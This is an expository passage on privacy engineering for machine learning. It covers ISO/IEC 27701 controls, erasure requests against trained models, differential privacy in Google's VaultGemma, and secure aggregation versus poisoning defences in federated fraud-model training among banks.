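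ISO/IEC 27701, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), has the usual clauses 4 to 10, with a privacy risk assessment in clause 6. Annex A contains the controls, Annex B has 30 pages of guidance on them, and Annex D maps the standard to the GDPR. DNV, which sells certification, says the new edition is clearer about personal data in AI. That may be an overstatement, since the contents list has no clause or annex on AI, and DNV also says the requirements and guidance come from existing standards.

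Annex A has one table of controls for controllers, another for processors, and a third on security for both. The control numbers below come from the table for controllers, and the last column shows how each control applies to the energy supplier.

| Duty | Control | What it means for the supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A.1.2.2 | Record that the model drafts replies to customers, and decide separately on any other use |
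| Minimisation | A.1.4.5 | Remove names, addresses and account numbers from the emails before training |
| Retention | A.1.4.8 | Set deletion dates for the emails, the training files, the stored questions and the model itself |
| Access, correction and erasure | A.1.3.7 | Search all of these for a customer's data, although no one can search parameters by name |
| Transfer | A.1.5.2 | Find out which countries host the model, since copying it abroad also copies any personal data inside it |

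If the supplier deletes its emails after two years but uses a model trained on them for five, anything the model memorised lasts three years longer than the supplier's retention policy allows. The model therefore needs its own deletion date, or a retraining date that matches the policy.

Under the GDPR, a cloud company that hosts the assistant for the supplier is a processor and may process the customers' data only on the supplier's instructions. It must help the supplier answer customers' requests, and must delete or return the data when the contract ends. If the cloud company uses the customers' questions to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that training because it has decided the purpose. The supplier's contract with the cloud company should therefore specify who may train models on which data.

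A certificate to ISO/IEC 27701 doesn't show that an organisation complies with the GDPR, because the standard is meant to work under any country's law. A European committee with its secretariat at DIN is drafting refinements for the GDPR in prEN 17926, which went out for comment in May 2026. Under that draft, an organisation must apply every control that fits its role as controller or processor, so it has much less freedom to leave controls out than under ISO/IEC 27001. It must also let people restrict the use of their data while it checks a complaint that the data are inaccurate, in principle by technical means such as labelling. A fact in a trained model can't be labelled the way a database record can, because it is spread across the model's parameters.

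### A customer asks for erasure after training

A former customer of the energy supplier asks it to erase everything it holds about her. Her emails describe an illness and a dispute over a bill, and the supplier used them to train its assistant two months ago. The supplier normally has one month to respond.

The supplier first checks whether the right to erasure applies and whether the law requires it to keep any records, such as invoices. It then deletes her emails, her entries in the training files and any stored questions about her. Even this part is not well studied. Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies from 2018 to 2025 and found little evidence on how well retention and erasure work at scale, or on how organisations resolve conflicts between erasure requests and legal duties to keep data.

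If the model passes the EDPB's test, it contains no personal data and the supplier has nothing to erase from it. Otherwise, the supplier has three technical options.

**Retraining** gives the strongest evidence. The supplier removes her emails, retrains from the version of the model it bought, and destroys the old model. The supplier can then use its list of training files and a log of the run to show that her emails had no influence on the new parameters. An auditor can check this without attacking the model. But the supplier also has to find other people's emails that mention her, and it can't remove anything the original developer collected about her from the web. She would have to ask the developer to do that, and retraining is much more expensive for the developer.

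Developers can reduce the retraining needed by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. One request then requires retraining only one model, but this advantage shrinks quickly as requests come in. If 30 randomly distributed customers ask in the same month, their data will on average fall into about 16 of the 20 parts. The combined system may also be less accurate than one model trained on everything.

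**Output filtering** is the cheapest option. A program checks each answer and blocks those that contain the customer's name or account number. The supplier can show that the filter works for the questions it has tried, but not that the data are gone. A filter that searches for her name will miss "the woman in Mill Lane who complained about her bill while she was ill". It may also block answers about other customers with the same name, and it has to store some identifying detail about her to recognise it. The EDPB notes that measures on outputs can make data harder to obtain through queries without affecting what someone with direct access to the model could extract. A filter can therefore help with the Board's second condition but not the first.

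**Machine unlearning** is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. One common method trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly while keeping its performance on other text. The supplier can then test whether the model still completes sentences from the customer's emails. If it doesn't, this test can't distinguish whether the information is gone or the model has only become less likely to produce it.

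In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that quantisation can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Quantisation stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general performance, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and this rose to 83% after quantisation to four bits. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding undid much of the change. A supplier that relies on unlearning should therefore repeat its tests on the exact version it runs, and again whenever it compresses or adapts the model.

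Membership inference is an unreliable way to check whether unlearning worked for an erasure request, which concerns one person's data. Hayes and colleagues found that its results on single records are often no better than a coin toss, so a test that finds no trace of the customer's emails is weak evidence that none remains. The best comparison is with a model retrained without her data, but a supplier that has such a model can use it instead of the unlearned one.

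It is unclear which of these options the law requires. The EDPB doesn't say that an output filter or unlearning is enough to meet a request for erasure. It lists both among the extra measures that can help a company justify its legitimate interest, and warns against confusing such measures with what the GDPR already requires. It mentions retraining as a way for a developer to remedy unlawful training, which an authority may consider before ordering the deletion of a model.

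The Digital Omnibus could settle part of the question. The Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026) quotes a proposed rule for companies that find sensitive data, such as health records, in a training dataset or a model. The company would have to remove the data. If that took disproportionate effort, the Commission's proposal would instead require the company to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A paper from the Council of the EU suggested limiting the exception for sensitive data to data that are incidental and residual. The rule covers data the company finds itself, not requests from individuals, but if it passes, companies will probably argue that a filter should be enough for those requests too. That argument is somewhat convincing for a small deployer with one request, but much less so for a developer that collected the data carelessly and now finds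 removal expensive.

Until that is settled, the supplier's best protection is to keep personal data out of the parameters. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones where the real ones don't matter, and leaving time between collecting data and training on it so that people can object. The assistant can look up customers' details in a database when it needs them, and deleting them there takes effect from the next question.

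The supplier can turn this into a system requirement that no training file shall contain a customer's name, address or account number. To test it, staff add emails from 500 invented customers to the raw data, run the cleaning program and search the output for those customers' names. If six names are still there, the program probably misses about 1.2% of real names too, or roughly 3,600 customers. The supplier can then improve the program before training the model. The search won't find emails that identify people without naming them, such as one from the only dialysis patient in a village, so the supplier still has to test whether personal data can be extracted from the finished model.

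## A language model trained with differential privacy: turning a mathematical guarantee into a requirement

Removing names from training data still leaves emails that identify people in other ways. Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of data can influence the trained model, so the developer doesn't have to recognise which data is personal. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it had trained this way from scratch. Google also published the numbers that define its guarantee, so a company that wants similar protection can see what it has to specify.

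### What Google guarantees

Google trained VaultGemma on the same data as its earlier Gemma 2 27B model, about 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and science articles. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee with ε (epsilon) of at most 2.0 and δ (delta) of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of protection is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence may contain several people's forum posts or a fifth of one person's essay.

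At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open model of its kind. Google has since used differential privacy to fine-tune existing models with several billion parameters, training them further on new data. But *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a February description of Google's software, names only VaultGemma as pretrained this way. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), from November, also uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. A company may have pretrained a larger model this way without announcing it.

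### The definition

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit, here one sequence. Let S be any set of models that the training could produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ were both zero, no sequence would affect the result, so the model could learn nothing. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so adding or removing one sequence can raise the probability of any outcome to at most about 7.4 times its original value, plus δ.

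The δ allows for rare events in which the ratio doesn't hold. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for NIST, shows why δ must be small. If δ is greater than 1/n, a procedure that publishes one random record out of n in full can still meet the definition.

VaultGemma's δ is less reassuring by this measure than it looks. Its thirteen trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and its δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is slightly more than one divided by that number. Taken alone, ε and δ would therefore permit a procedure that published a whole sequence. Google's training doesn't work like that, because its noise makes leaks steadily less likely the larger they are. But a customer can't tell this from ε and δ without knowing the training method.

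### How private training works

In each step of ordinary training, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one. The gradient is the change to the parameters that would most quickly improve the model's prediction of that example. The program then adjusts the model by the average gradient. Private training adds three things:

1. The program clips each gradient to a maximum length. If the limit is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). However unusual a sequence is, it can't move the total by more than 1.
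2. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every parameter. For VaultGemma, the standard deviation of the noise was 0.614 times the clipping limit.
3. Accounting software calculates the total privacy loss over all the steps, of which VaultGemma had 100,000.

The noise of 0.614 is smaller than the largest possible contribution, which is 1, so an attacker who knew which sequences might be in a batch and saw the noisy total could often tell whether a particular one was there. Much of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing which sequences are in each batch. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences. A given sequence had a chance of about one in 24,500 of being in any particular batch, and the model used it about four times in all. The guarantee therefore holds only if the program chooses sequences at random. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the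 model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) report that the team first loaded data in uniform batches and had to change this to get the best guarantee.

The simplest way to account for privacy loss is to add up the ε of every step. Ten analyses of the same data with ε = 0.1 each have a total of at most 1. To keep the total over 100,000 steps to 2, each step could have an ε of only 0.00002, and the noise needed would drown out what the model was meant to learn. Google's software instead tracks the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss, which gives a much lower total for the same noise.

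Large batches help because patterns shared by many sequences add up while the noise stays the same size. Sinha and McKenna therefore advise training a much smaller model on much larger batches than a developer would use without differential privacy. Training VaultGemma took 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, a lot of hardware for a small model.

### What the guarantee means for membership inference

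An attacker who wants to know whether a sequence was in the training data can use any method, but in the end has to answer yes or no. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers yes. If the sequence was in the data, the probability of a yes is the true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, that probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

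Suppose the attacker wrongly identifies 1% of the sequences outside the training data as being in it. With ε = 2, the attacker can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of the sequences that were in it, and δ is too small to affect this figure. The limit holds whatever the attacker's computing power, even if the attacker knows every other sequence in the dataset. A company that tests its model only against known attacks can't claim such a limit.

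The same guarantee looks weaker if the attacker can tolerate more mistakes. At a false positive rate of 10%, the limit rises to 74%. If a sequence is equally likely to have been in the data or not, the formula allows an attacker to be right up to 88% of the time. In practical settings, the attacks that Hayes and colleagues tested did worse than that, even against models without this protection. So for a typical web page, ε = 2 rules out little that attackers could otherwise do. The guarantee is more valuable for unusual text that a model would otherwise memorise, and against attackers who need to be nearly certain.

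### Why the unit matters

The 7.4% applies to one sequence, but a person may appear in many. Applying the definition twice gives the limit for two sequences. Removing the first can multiply a probability by at most e^ε and add at most δ, and removing the second can do the same. Together, they can multiply the probability by at most e^(2ε) and add at most (1 + e^ε) × δ. For k sequences, the factor is e^(kε).

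| Sequences about one person | ε for that person | Most the attacker can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | No useful limit |
| 10 | 20 | No useful limit |

For someone with ten sequences in the training data, the factor is about 485 million, so the guarantee offers practically no protection. An attack might still fail, but the guarantee no longer rules out a successful one. To protect this person as well as VaultGemma protects someone with one sequence, Google would have needed an ε of 0.2 per sequence, which would have required more noise or a different training set-up.

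Someone with a single web page may not be protected either, because Google included some documents up to seven times, though most of them fewer than three, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where a developer knows which data belong to which user. Developers can rarely know this for text from the web. Sinha and McKenna also write that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one sequence. This description is generous, because the guarantee still allows one sequence to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 7.4.

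A more basic problem for the people in Google's data is that Google also released Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data without differential privacy. Near and Darais warn about such cases because differential privacy in one release does not reduce the risk from another. An attacker interested in someone's web page can query Gemma 2 instead.

### What the tests found

Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact matches and no near matches (at most 10% of the text different). All the earlier Gemma models they tested had memorised a detectable amount. Zero matches in a million is still compatible with a true rate of up to three in a million. If the passages were representative of the whole dataset, VaultGemma could still reproduce text from up to about 38,000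 training sequences.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, because a model is more likely to memorise repeated text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%. Nobody outside Google can confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and Gemma 2 2B's larger size may explain part of the difference. But the result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which gives little protection to text that appears in many sequences, as the table above shows.

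The loss in quality is easier to measure. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, from Sinha and colleagues.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
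| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. The largest loss is in general knowledge, which makes sense because many facts appear in only a few places. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that VaultGemma also states more falsehoods. When they asked both models for encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, about 40% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50% for Gemma 2 2B. VaultGemma often made something up when it had failed to learn a fact, instead of leaving the fact out. An energy supplier that trains an assistant on its customers' emails with differential privacy should therefore have it look up tariffs and opening hours in a database.

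### How to judge a claim of differential privacy

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It keeps the draft's main device, a pyramid of things to check. In the draft, ε is at the top, with the unit of privacy below it. Further down are the correctness of the algorithm, its accuracy and bias, then security, access control and how the organisation collects its data. Each level depends on those beneath it. For example, if someone steals the original emails, the supplier's careful training of the model no longer protects them.

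According to the draft, an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many organisations use values between 1 and 20, and values near the top of that range don't always protect people in practice. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is near the cautious end of that range. Near and Darais consider the unit more important than ε in many ways, and advise against directly comparing guarantees that have different units. Comparing ε values can also mislead when δ differs. The same guarantee can have an ε of 1.45 with a δ of 10⁻², or 4.39 with a δ of 10⁻²⁰, so a vendor can make its ε look better by choosing a larger δ.

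Two ISO/IEC standards cover the subject more broadly. ISO/IEC 20889 (2018) defines de-identification terms and classifies techniques, and ISO/IEC 27559 (2022) provides a framework for organisations that de-identify data. They help an organisation describe its methods and manage the risk that someone will re-identify people in the data. This risk remains even after names are removed. Near and Darais recall that in 1997 Latanya Sweeney used gender, postcode and date of birth to find the governor of Massachusetts in a supposedly de-identified medical database.

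None of these documents sets an ε that every organisation must meet, or settles which unit to use for a language model or how much accuracy to give up. Near and Darais wanted a later standard to prescribe parameter settings, so that certified systems could reassure people who can't follow the mathematics. That would help buyers, but a single number would be hard to defend, because ε = 2 for everything a customer has ever written is a far stronger guarantee than ε = 2 for one email. NIST says there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness, and that organisations must decide each time they use the technique.

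A duty to disclose would be easier to agree on. *We Need a Standard* (2025) found that existing registries of differential privacy projects don't always label the unit clearly. One practitioner in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) called a single pair of ε and δ a poor basis for judging the risk of attack, and wanted the full range of pairs. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public registry, which could at least show a company what others in its position have chosen.

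### Writing the requirement

In a handbook on privacy-preserving computation, the UN (2023) advises stating privacy requirements in terms of each technology's specific parameters. Suppose the energy supplier wants to train its reply assistant on emails from 300,000 customers. Its system requirement could read as follows (the figures are invented).

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The supplier shall train the assistant on customers' emails only with differential privacy, with ε no greater than 2 and δ no greater than 10⁻⁷. The total shall include trial runs on real emails. |
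| Unit | The guarantee shall cover all the emails from one customer together. The program shall select customers at random, not emails, and clip each customer's combined gradient. |
| Accounting | Engineers shall calculate ε with a maintained public library, using the sampling method that the program actually uses, and keep the calculation and the training log. |
| Test | Testers shall attempt membership inference with invented customers. The supplier shall not release the model if they identify more than 110 of the 1,000 whose emails were in the training data. |
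| Owner | The head of data protection shall approve these values, any change to them and each release. |

The supplier chose a δ well below one in 300,000. The draft's usual value for comparing guarantees, 10⁻⁵, would have been too large for a dataset of this size. Protecting each customer rather than each email also fits the EDPB's test of anonymity better, because that test applies to every person.

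For the test, staff write emails from 11,000 invented customers and add the emails of 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to the training data. Testers adjust their attack until it wrongly identifies 100 of the 10,000 customers left out as included. If the guarantee holds, the attack should then correctly identify at most about 74 of the 1,000 on average. The limit of 110 allows for chance, so a higher number would be strong evidence of a mistake in the clipping, noise or accounting. A result within the limit is weaker evidence that the training was done correctly, because a better attack might identify more customers, so the supplier should rely mainly on the calculation and the log.

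Many organisations would write "use appropriate PETs" instead. A team could meet that requirement by setting ε to 2 for each email, which leaves a customer who has written ten with practically no guarantee. It could also set ε to 20, or just mask the names. All three would justify the same entry in a Statement of Applicability, and an auditor would have no figure to check them against. With the full requirement, the auditor can ask for the calculation and reject the model if ε is 2.3.

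Even under the full requirement, a neighbour whom several customers complain about does not get the protection a customer gets, because details about the neighbour are spread across other people's emails. The guarantee also does not cover what the purchased model learned before the supplier adapted it. Starting from VaultGemma would help, but it accepts only 1,024 tokens of input, which a long complaint could exceed.

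Retraining on the same customers' emails weakens the privacy guarantee. If the supplier trains a new model every year with ε = 2, a customer whose emails go into three of them has a total ε of up to 6, which is too high to usefully limit an attacker's success at a 1% false positive rate. The supplier could keep the total at 2 by dividing it among the three models, but each would then need more noise. It could also retrain less often, or leave out customers whose emails it has already used.

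## Banks train a shared fraud model: when privacy protection hides an attack

Differential privacy limits what a finished model reveals, but the energy supplier in the last example still has all its customers' emails in one place. Banks that want to detect fraud together can't freely share their customers' records, even though a payment can look normal to the sending bank and suspicious to the receiving bank. In 2025 Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 banks and other organisations, tested a way for banks to train one fraud model without pooling their data. Techniques that keep each bank's contribution secret also make it harder to detect tampering with those contributions.

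### What Swift tested

On 15 September 2025, Swift (2025) announced the results of experiments with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. In one experiment, participants checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time. In the other, they used federated learning to train a model on ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on a single institution's data.

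That is promising but hard to interpret. "Twice as effective" could mean a rise from 5% of frauds caught to 10%, or from 45% to 90%, and the announcement includes neither the rates nor the number of false alarms. How closely artificial frauds resemble real ones depends on the program that generates them. Swift compared the shared model with a single bank's model, not with one trained on all the banks' pooled data, so the result doesn't show how much the privacy protection reduced accuracy.

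Swift reports that participants combined federated learning with other privacy-enhancing technologies, but doesn't name those technologies. Nine months earlier, *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) described a design that used trusted execution environments and secure aggregation. A Swift spokesperson told GTR that the pilot would test whether anyone could recover data from the trained models (*Swift signs up major banks to AI fraud prevention pilots*). Swift's announcement doesn't report the result.

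Teams in the UK-US PETs Prize Challenges of 2022 and 2023 had already worked on the same problem, building federated systems to detect anomalous payments. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* describes the synthetic data they used, which represented Swift's network and the records of partner banks.

Swift planned to recruit more participants and then run a second phase on real transactions. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published results from that phase or put the shared model into live use. Five banks in Singapore have instead begun pooling the transaction data itself, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026), and the central bank is due to launch a study of a shared detection system in 2027. Whoever runs a pooled system can inspect the records for tampering, but a single breach could expose customers of all five banks.

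### A round of federated learning

In the design that Dave and Santhanagopalan describe, each round of training has four steps:

1. Swift sends a copy of its current model to every bank.
2. Each bank trains its copy on its own transactions, including its record of which ones were fraudulent.
3. Each bank sends back an update, meaning the changes to the model's parameters, and keeps the transactions.
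4. Swift averages the updates, usually giving more weight to banks with more data, and applies the average to the shared model. The next round starts from there.

An update can still reveal the data behind it. A very simple model multiplies each feature of a payment by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. When a bank trains this model on a single payment, the change to each weight is proportional to the model's error times the corresponding feature, and the change to the constant is proportional to the error alone. If the update is 4.6 for the weight on the amount in thousands of euros, 1.5 for the weight on the hour, and 0.5 for the constant, anyone who sees it can divide the first two numbers by the third and recover a payment of €9,200 at three in the morning.

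Real updates blend many payments and come from more complicated models, which makes recovery harder but still possible in some cases. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstruct sensitive training data from updates. A bank therefore can't assume that its updates fall outside data protection law just because the records never left its servers.

### How secure aggregation hides the updates

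Swift needs only the total of the updates to calculate an average. Suppose three banks want to change one parameter by 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of banks first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One bank adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Bank | Update | Masks | Number sent to Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 (with B), +2 (with C) | 11 |
| B | 7 | −5 (with A), +3 (with C) | 5 |
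| C | 1 | −2 (with A), −3 (with B) | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Swift receives 11, 5 and −4, which add up to the correct total of 12, but it doesn't see any bank's own number. Real systems draw the masks from a huge range and let the results wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that a masked number gives no hint of the original's size. They must also handle lost connections, because a disconnected bank's masks would no longer cancel. The banks can split the secrets behind the masks among themselves in advance, so that enough of them together can remove any mask left over.

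The total itself reveals some information about the banks' individual numbers. Bank A knows its own number was 4, so the other two must add up to 8. If A and B share their numbers, they can work out C's exactly. With 13 banks, 12 would have to collude to do this. But if one bank misses a round and the others send much the same updates as in the previous round, the difference between the two rounds' totals is close to the missing bank's update.

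*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested a dishonest server that received only aggregated updates. The totals still revealed enough about the training data for the server to poison the model. The UN handbook's distinction between input privacy and output privacy helps explain this result. Input privacy means that whoever does the computing can't see or derive the inputs. Output privacy means that the result doesn't disclose more about the inputs than their owners allow. Secure aggregation provides input privacy, but the banks would need something else, such as differential privacy, for output privacy.

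### Why hidden updates are hard to check

A criminal group with an accomplice at one bank could poison the shared model by labelling its own frauds as legitimate, or by altering the bank's update directly, so that the model treats payments to certain accounts as safe. The other 12 banks would then receive the corrupted model.

In the example above, suppose Bank C sends 100 instead of 1. The total rises from 12 to 111, and the average from 4 to 37. If Swift could see the three updates, it could instead use the median, the middle value, which rises only from 4 to 7. With secure aggregation, Swift may notice that 111 is unusually high, but it can't tell which bank caused it or calculate a median.

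Lycklama and colleagues show that an attacker needs little access. In one experiment, 3,383 participants trained a model to read handwritten digits, 30 per round. A single attacker in a single round made the model read sevens as ones by multiplying its update by 30, which roughly cancels out the averaging. An attacker who took part in every round kept the attack's success rate above 95%. These rates may not apply to a fraud model, but averaging updates without protection has the same weakness whatever the data.

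*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that methods for resisting malicious participants usually assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. A security team that wants to catch poisoning will therefore ask to inspect each bank's updates, while a privacy team will ask that nobody can see them. Each team can enter its control in the bank's Statement of Applicability as "applied", so the conflict may go unnoticed until engineers try to build the system.

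Inspection can reject useful updates, because an unusual update isn't necessarily malicious. The first bank hit by a new scam will send an update unlike the others. If Swift discards it as an outlier, the other banks miss the kind of warning they joined the project to get.

### Proving that an update is within bounds

Requiring a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can limit the damage while keeping the updates secret. Each bank first commits to its update, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. The bank then proves that every number lies within an agreed range and that the update as a whole isn't too large. If the limit in the example is 10, Bank C can't produce a valid proof for 100, but it can still send 10 instead of 1 and raise the total from 12 to 21.

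*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), a system developed partly at the bank J.P. Morgan, combines such proofs with secure aggregation. For a small model of about 16,000 parameters, each participant needs roughly 15 seconds of computing on one core of a recent laptop chip and sends 660 kilobytes each time the server adds up the updates. The server can remove a cheating participant and continue, whereas some earlier systems had to stop as soon as they detected one, which would let a single malicious bank block the training.

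This overhead is modest for a bank. If it grows in proportion to the model, a million parameters would take about 15 minutes per round. The assumptions are a bigger obstacle. Ma and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, even if its operator is curious about the data. Their published settings also assume that at most 5% of participants are corrupt, which makes sense for thousands of phones, but one corrupt bank in a group of 13 is almost 8%. Those settings also rely on a committee of 512 participants to help with decryption, so the banks would need a different configuration.

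The banks also have to choose the limit. If they average 13 equally weighted updates and cap the length of each at *B*, one bank can move the model by at most *B*/13 in a round. Over 26 rounds it could move the model by up to 2*B*, unless the other banks' updates pull it back. A lower limit slows the attacker but also shrinks the update from an honest bank that has learned something new.

In the experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, limits on updates stopped attacks on common inputs with hardly any loss of accuracy. They worked much less well against attacks on rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, because few honest participants had examples that would correct the model. Limits would therefore protect banks least against a criminal who only needs the model to miss an unusual kind of payment that the other banks rarely see.

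### Robust aggregation inside a secure computation

Another approach is to use secure multiparty computation to calculate the median, or a similar robust statistic, without revealing the updates. Each bank splits its number into random-looking shares and sends each share to a server run by a different organisation. For example, Bank A could split 4 into 9 and −5, B could split 7 into −2 and 9, and C could split 1 into 6 and −5. The first server adds its shares and gets 13, the second gets −1, and these add up to 12, the sum of the banks' numbers. With more elaborate steps, the servers can also multiply and compare hidden numbers. *PRECAD* (2021) uses two servers in this way to check that each update is within its limit.

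Homomorphic encryption can do a similar job with one server that never decrypts the updates. Another party must hold the key and keep it from the server's operator.

Both methods require a lot of computation because they rely on comparisons. An ordinary program can find the larger of two numbers by checking their digits from the left and stopping at the first difference. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that a secure computation has to process every digit, because stopping early would reveal where the numbers differ. For similar reasons, Lycklama and colleagues consider robust methods too computationally demanding to be practical under encryption.

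That judgement may be too pessimistic for a small group of banks. Krum, a well-known robust method that *ByzSFL* (2025) describes, measures how far each update lies from its nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the lowest total distance. Thirteen banks form 78 pairs, so measuring all the distances for a model with 16,000 parameters takes about 1.2 million multiplications. For the same model, a thousand phones would form almost 500,000 pairs and need about 8 billion multiplications. The banks' calculation looks manageable if they have their own data centres, even if each secure multiplication takes far longer than an ordinary one.

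However, a robust result can reveal some of what was meant to stay secret. The total of 12 in the example is no bank's own number, but the median of 4, 7 and 1 is 4, which is what Bank A sent. Krum reveals more because it selects one bank's entire update. All the banks could work out that update from the model they receive, though not necessarily whose it was. Averaging several acceptable updates avoids publishing any single one.

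With two servers, the banks also have to trust that the operators won't combine their shares. Ma and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most companies, because a company that runs both servers itself can hardly guarantee that they stay separate. A group of banks is probably better placed, because Swift could run one server and a central bank the other, and combining the shares could damage both operators' reputations.

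A less demanding compromise is to reveal totals for overlapping groups of banks. If the totals for two groups look wrong and only one bank belongs to both, that bank is the likely cause. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions a system, FedGT, that adapts this idea from group testing. Smaller groups make the attacker easier to find but give each bank less privacy.

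### Letting one party inspect the updates

The banks could instead let a program inspect every update inside trusted hardware, out of sight of the machine's operator. The program would discard suspicious updates and release only the average. It works on unencrypted numbers, so it is much faster than computing on encrypted ones and can use any robust method. But the banks have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and check that the hardware is running the program they agreed on.

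Dave and Santhanagopalan's design places Swift's server in trusted hardware and also uses secure aggregation. If the banks mask their updates before sending them, the program in the hardware can see only the total, so it can't check individual updates for poisoning either. It could do that only if the banks sent them unmasked. Neither the description of the design nor Swift's announcement mentions a defence against poisoned updates. All the transactions in the trial were artificial, so Swift may reasonably have left this for later.

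In a September 2026 experiment by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server could see the updates, so it compared the direction of each one with that of all the updates combined and excluded those that pointed elsewhere. It then published proofs that it had applied this rule correctly and averaged the remaining updates. Across the poisoning attacks and settings tested, the average accuracy loss stayed below 4%, and generating and checking the proofs took minutes. The method assumes that attackers control no more than half the participants.

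The proofs protect the banks from a server that tampers with the result, which secure aggregation by itself does not. They also hide which updates the server rejected, so an attacker can't use the rejections to learn what the server will accept. But the server's operator can read every bank's update. Lesaignoux and colleagues left out secure aggregation because solving all three problems at once was too much for one paper. The choice between this method and secure aggregation depends partly on whether Swift's members worry more about Swift or about one another.

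### What the standards cover

Annex C of ISO/IEC 27090 covers federated machine learning, according to ISO27001security. The banks should read it with clause 7, which is about how mitigations interact, because secure aggregation and inspecting updates interfere with each other.

Other ISO/IEC standards cover the underlying cryptography.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Possible use by the banks |
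|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19592 | Secret sharing | Two parts, published in 2016 and 2017 | Splitting updates, or the secrets behind masks |
| ISO/IEC 4922 | Secure multiparty computation | Parts 1 and 2 published in 2023 and 2024; Part 3 at the enquiry stage in autumn 2026 | Adding, multiplying and comparing hidden updates |
| ISO/IEC 18033-6 | Homomorphic encryption with a limited set of operations | Published in 2019 | Adding up encrypted updates |
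| ISO/IEC 28033 | Fully homomorphic encryption | Several parts, still in draft in 2025 | Comparing encrypted updates |

These standards specify mechanisms. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 4922, for example, sets out how several parties add and multiply numbers split into shares as described in ISO/IEC 19592-2. The two methods in ISO/IEC 18033-6 let a server add encrypted numbers, so it can compute a total but not a median. An engineer can use such a standard to check that a product calculates correctly, and a buyer can name it in a contract.

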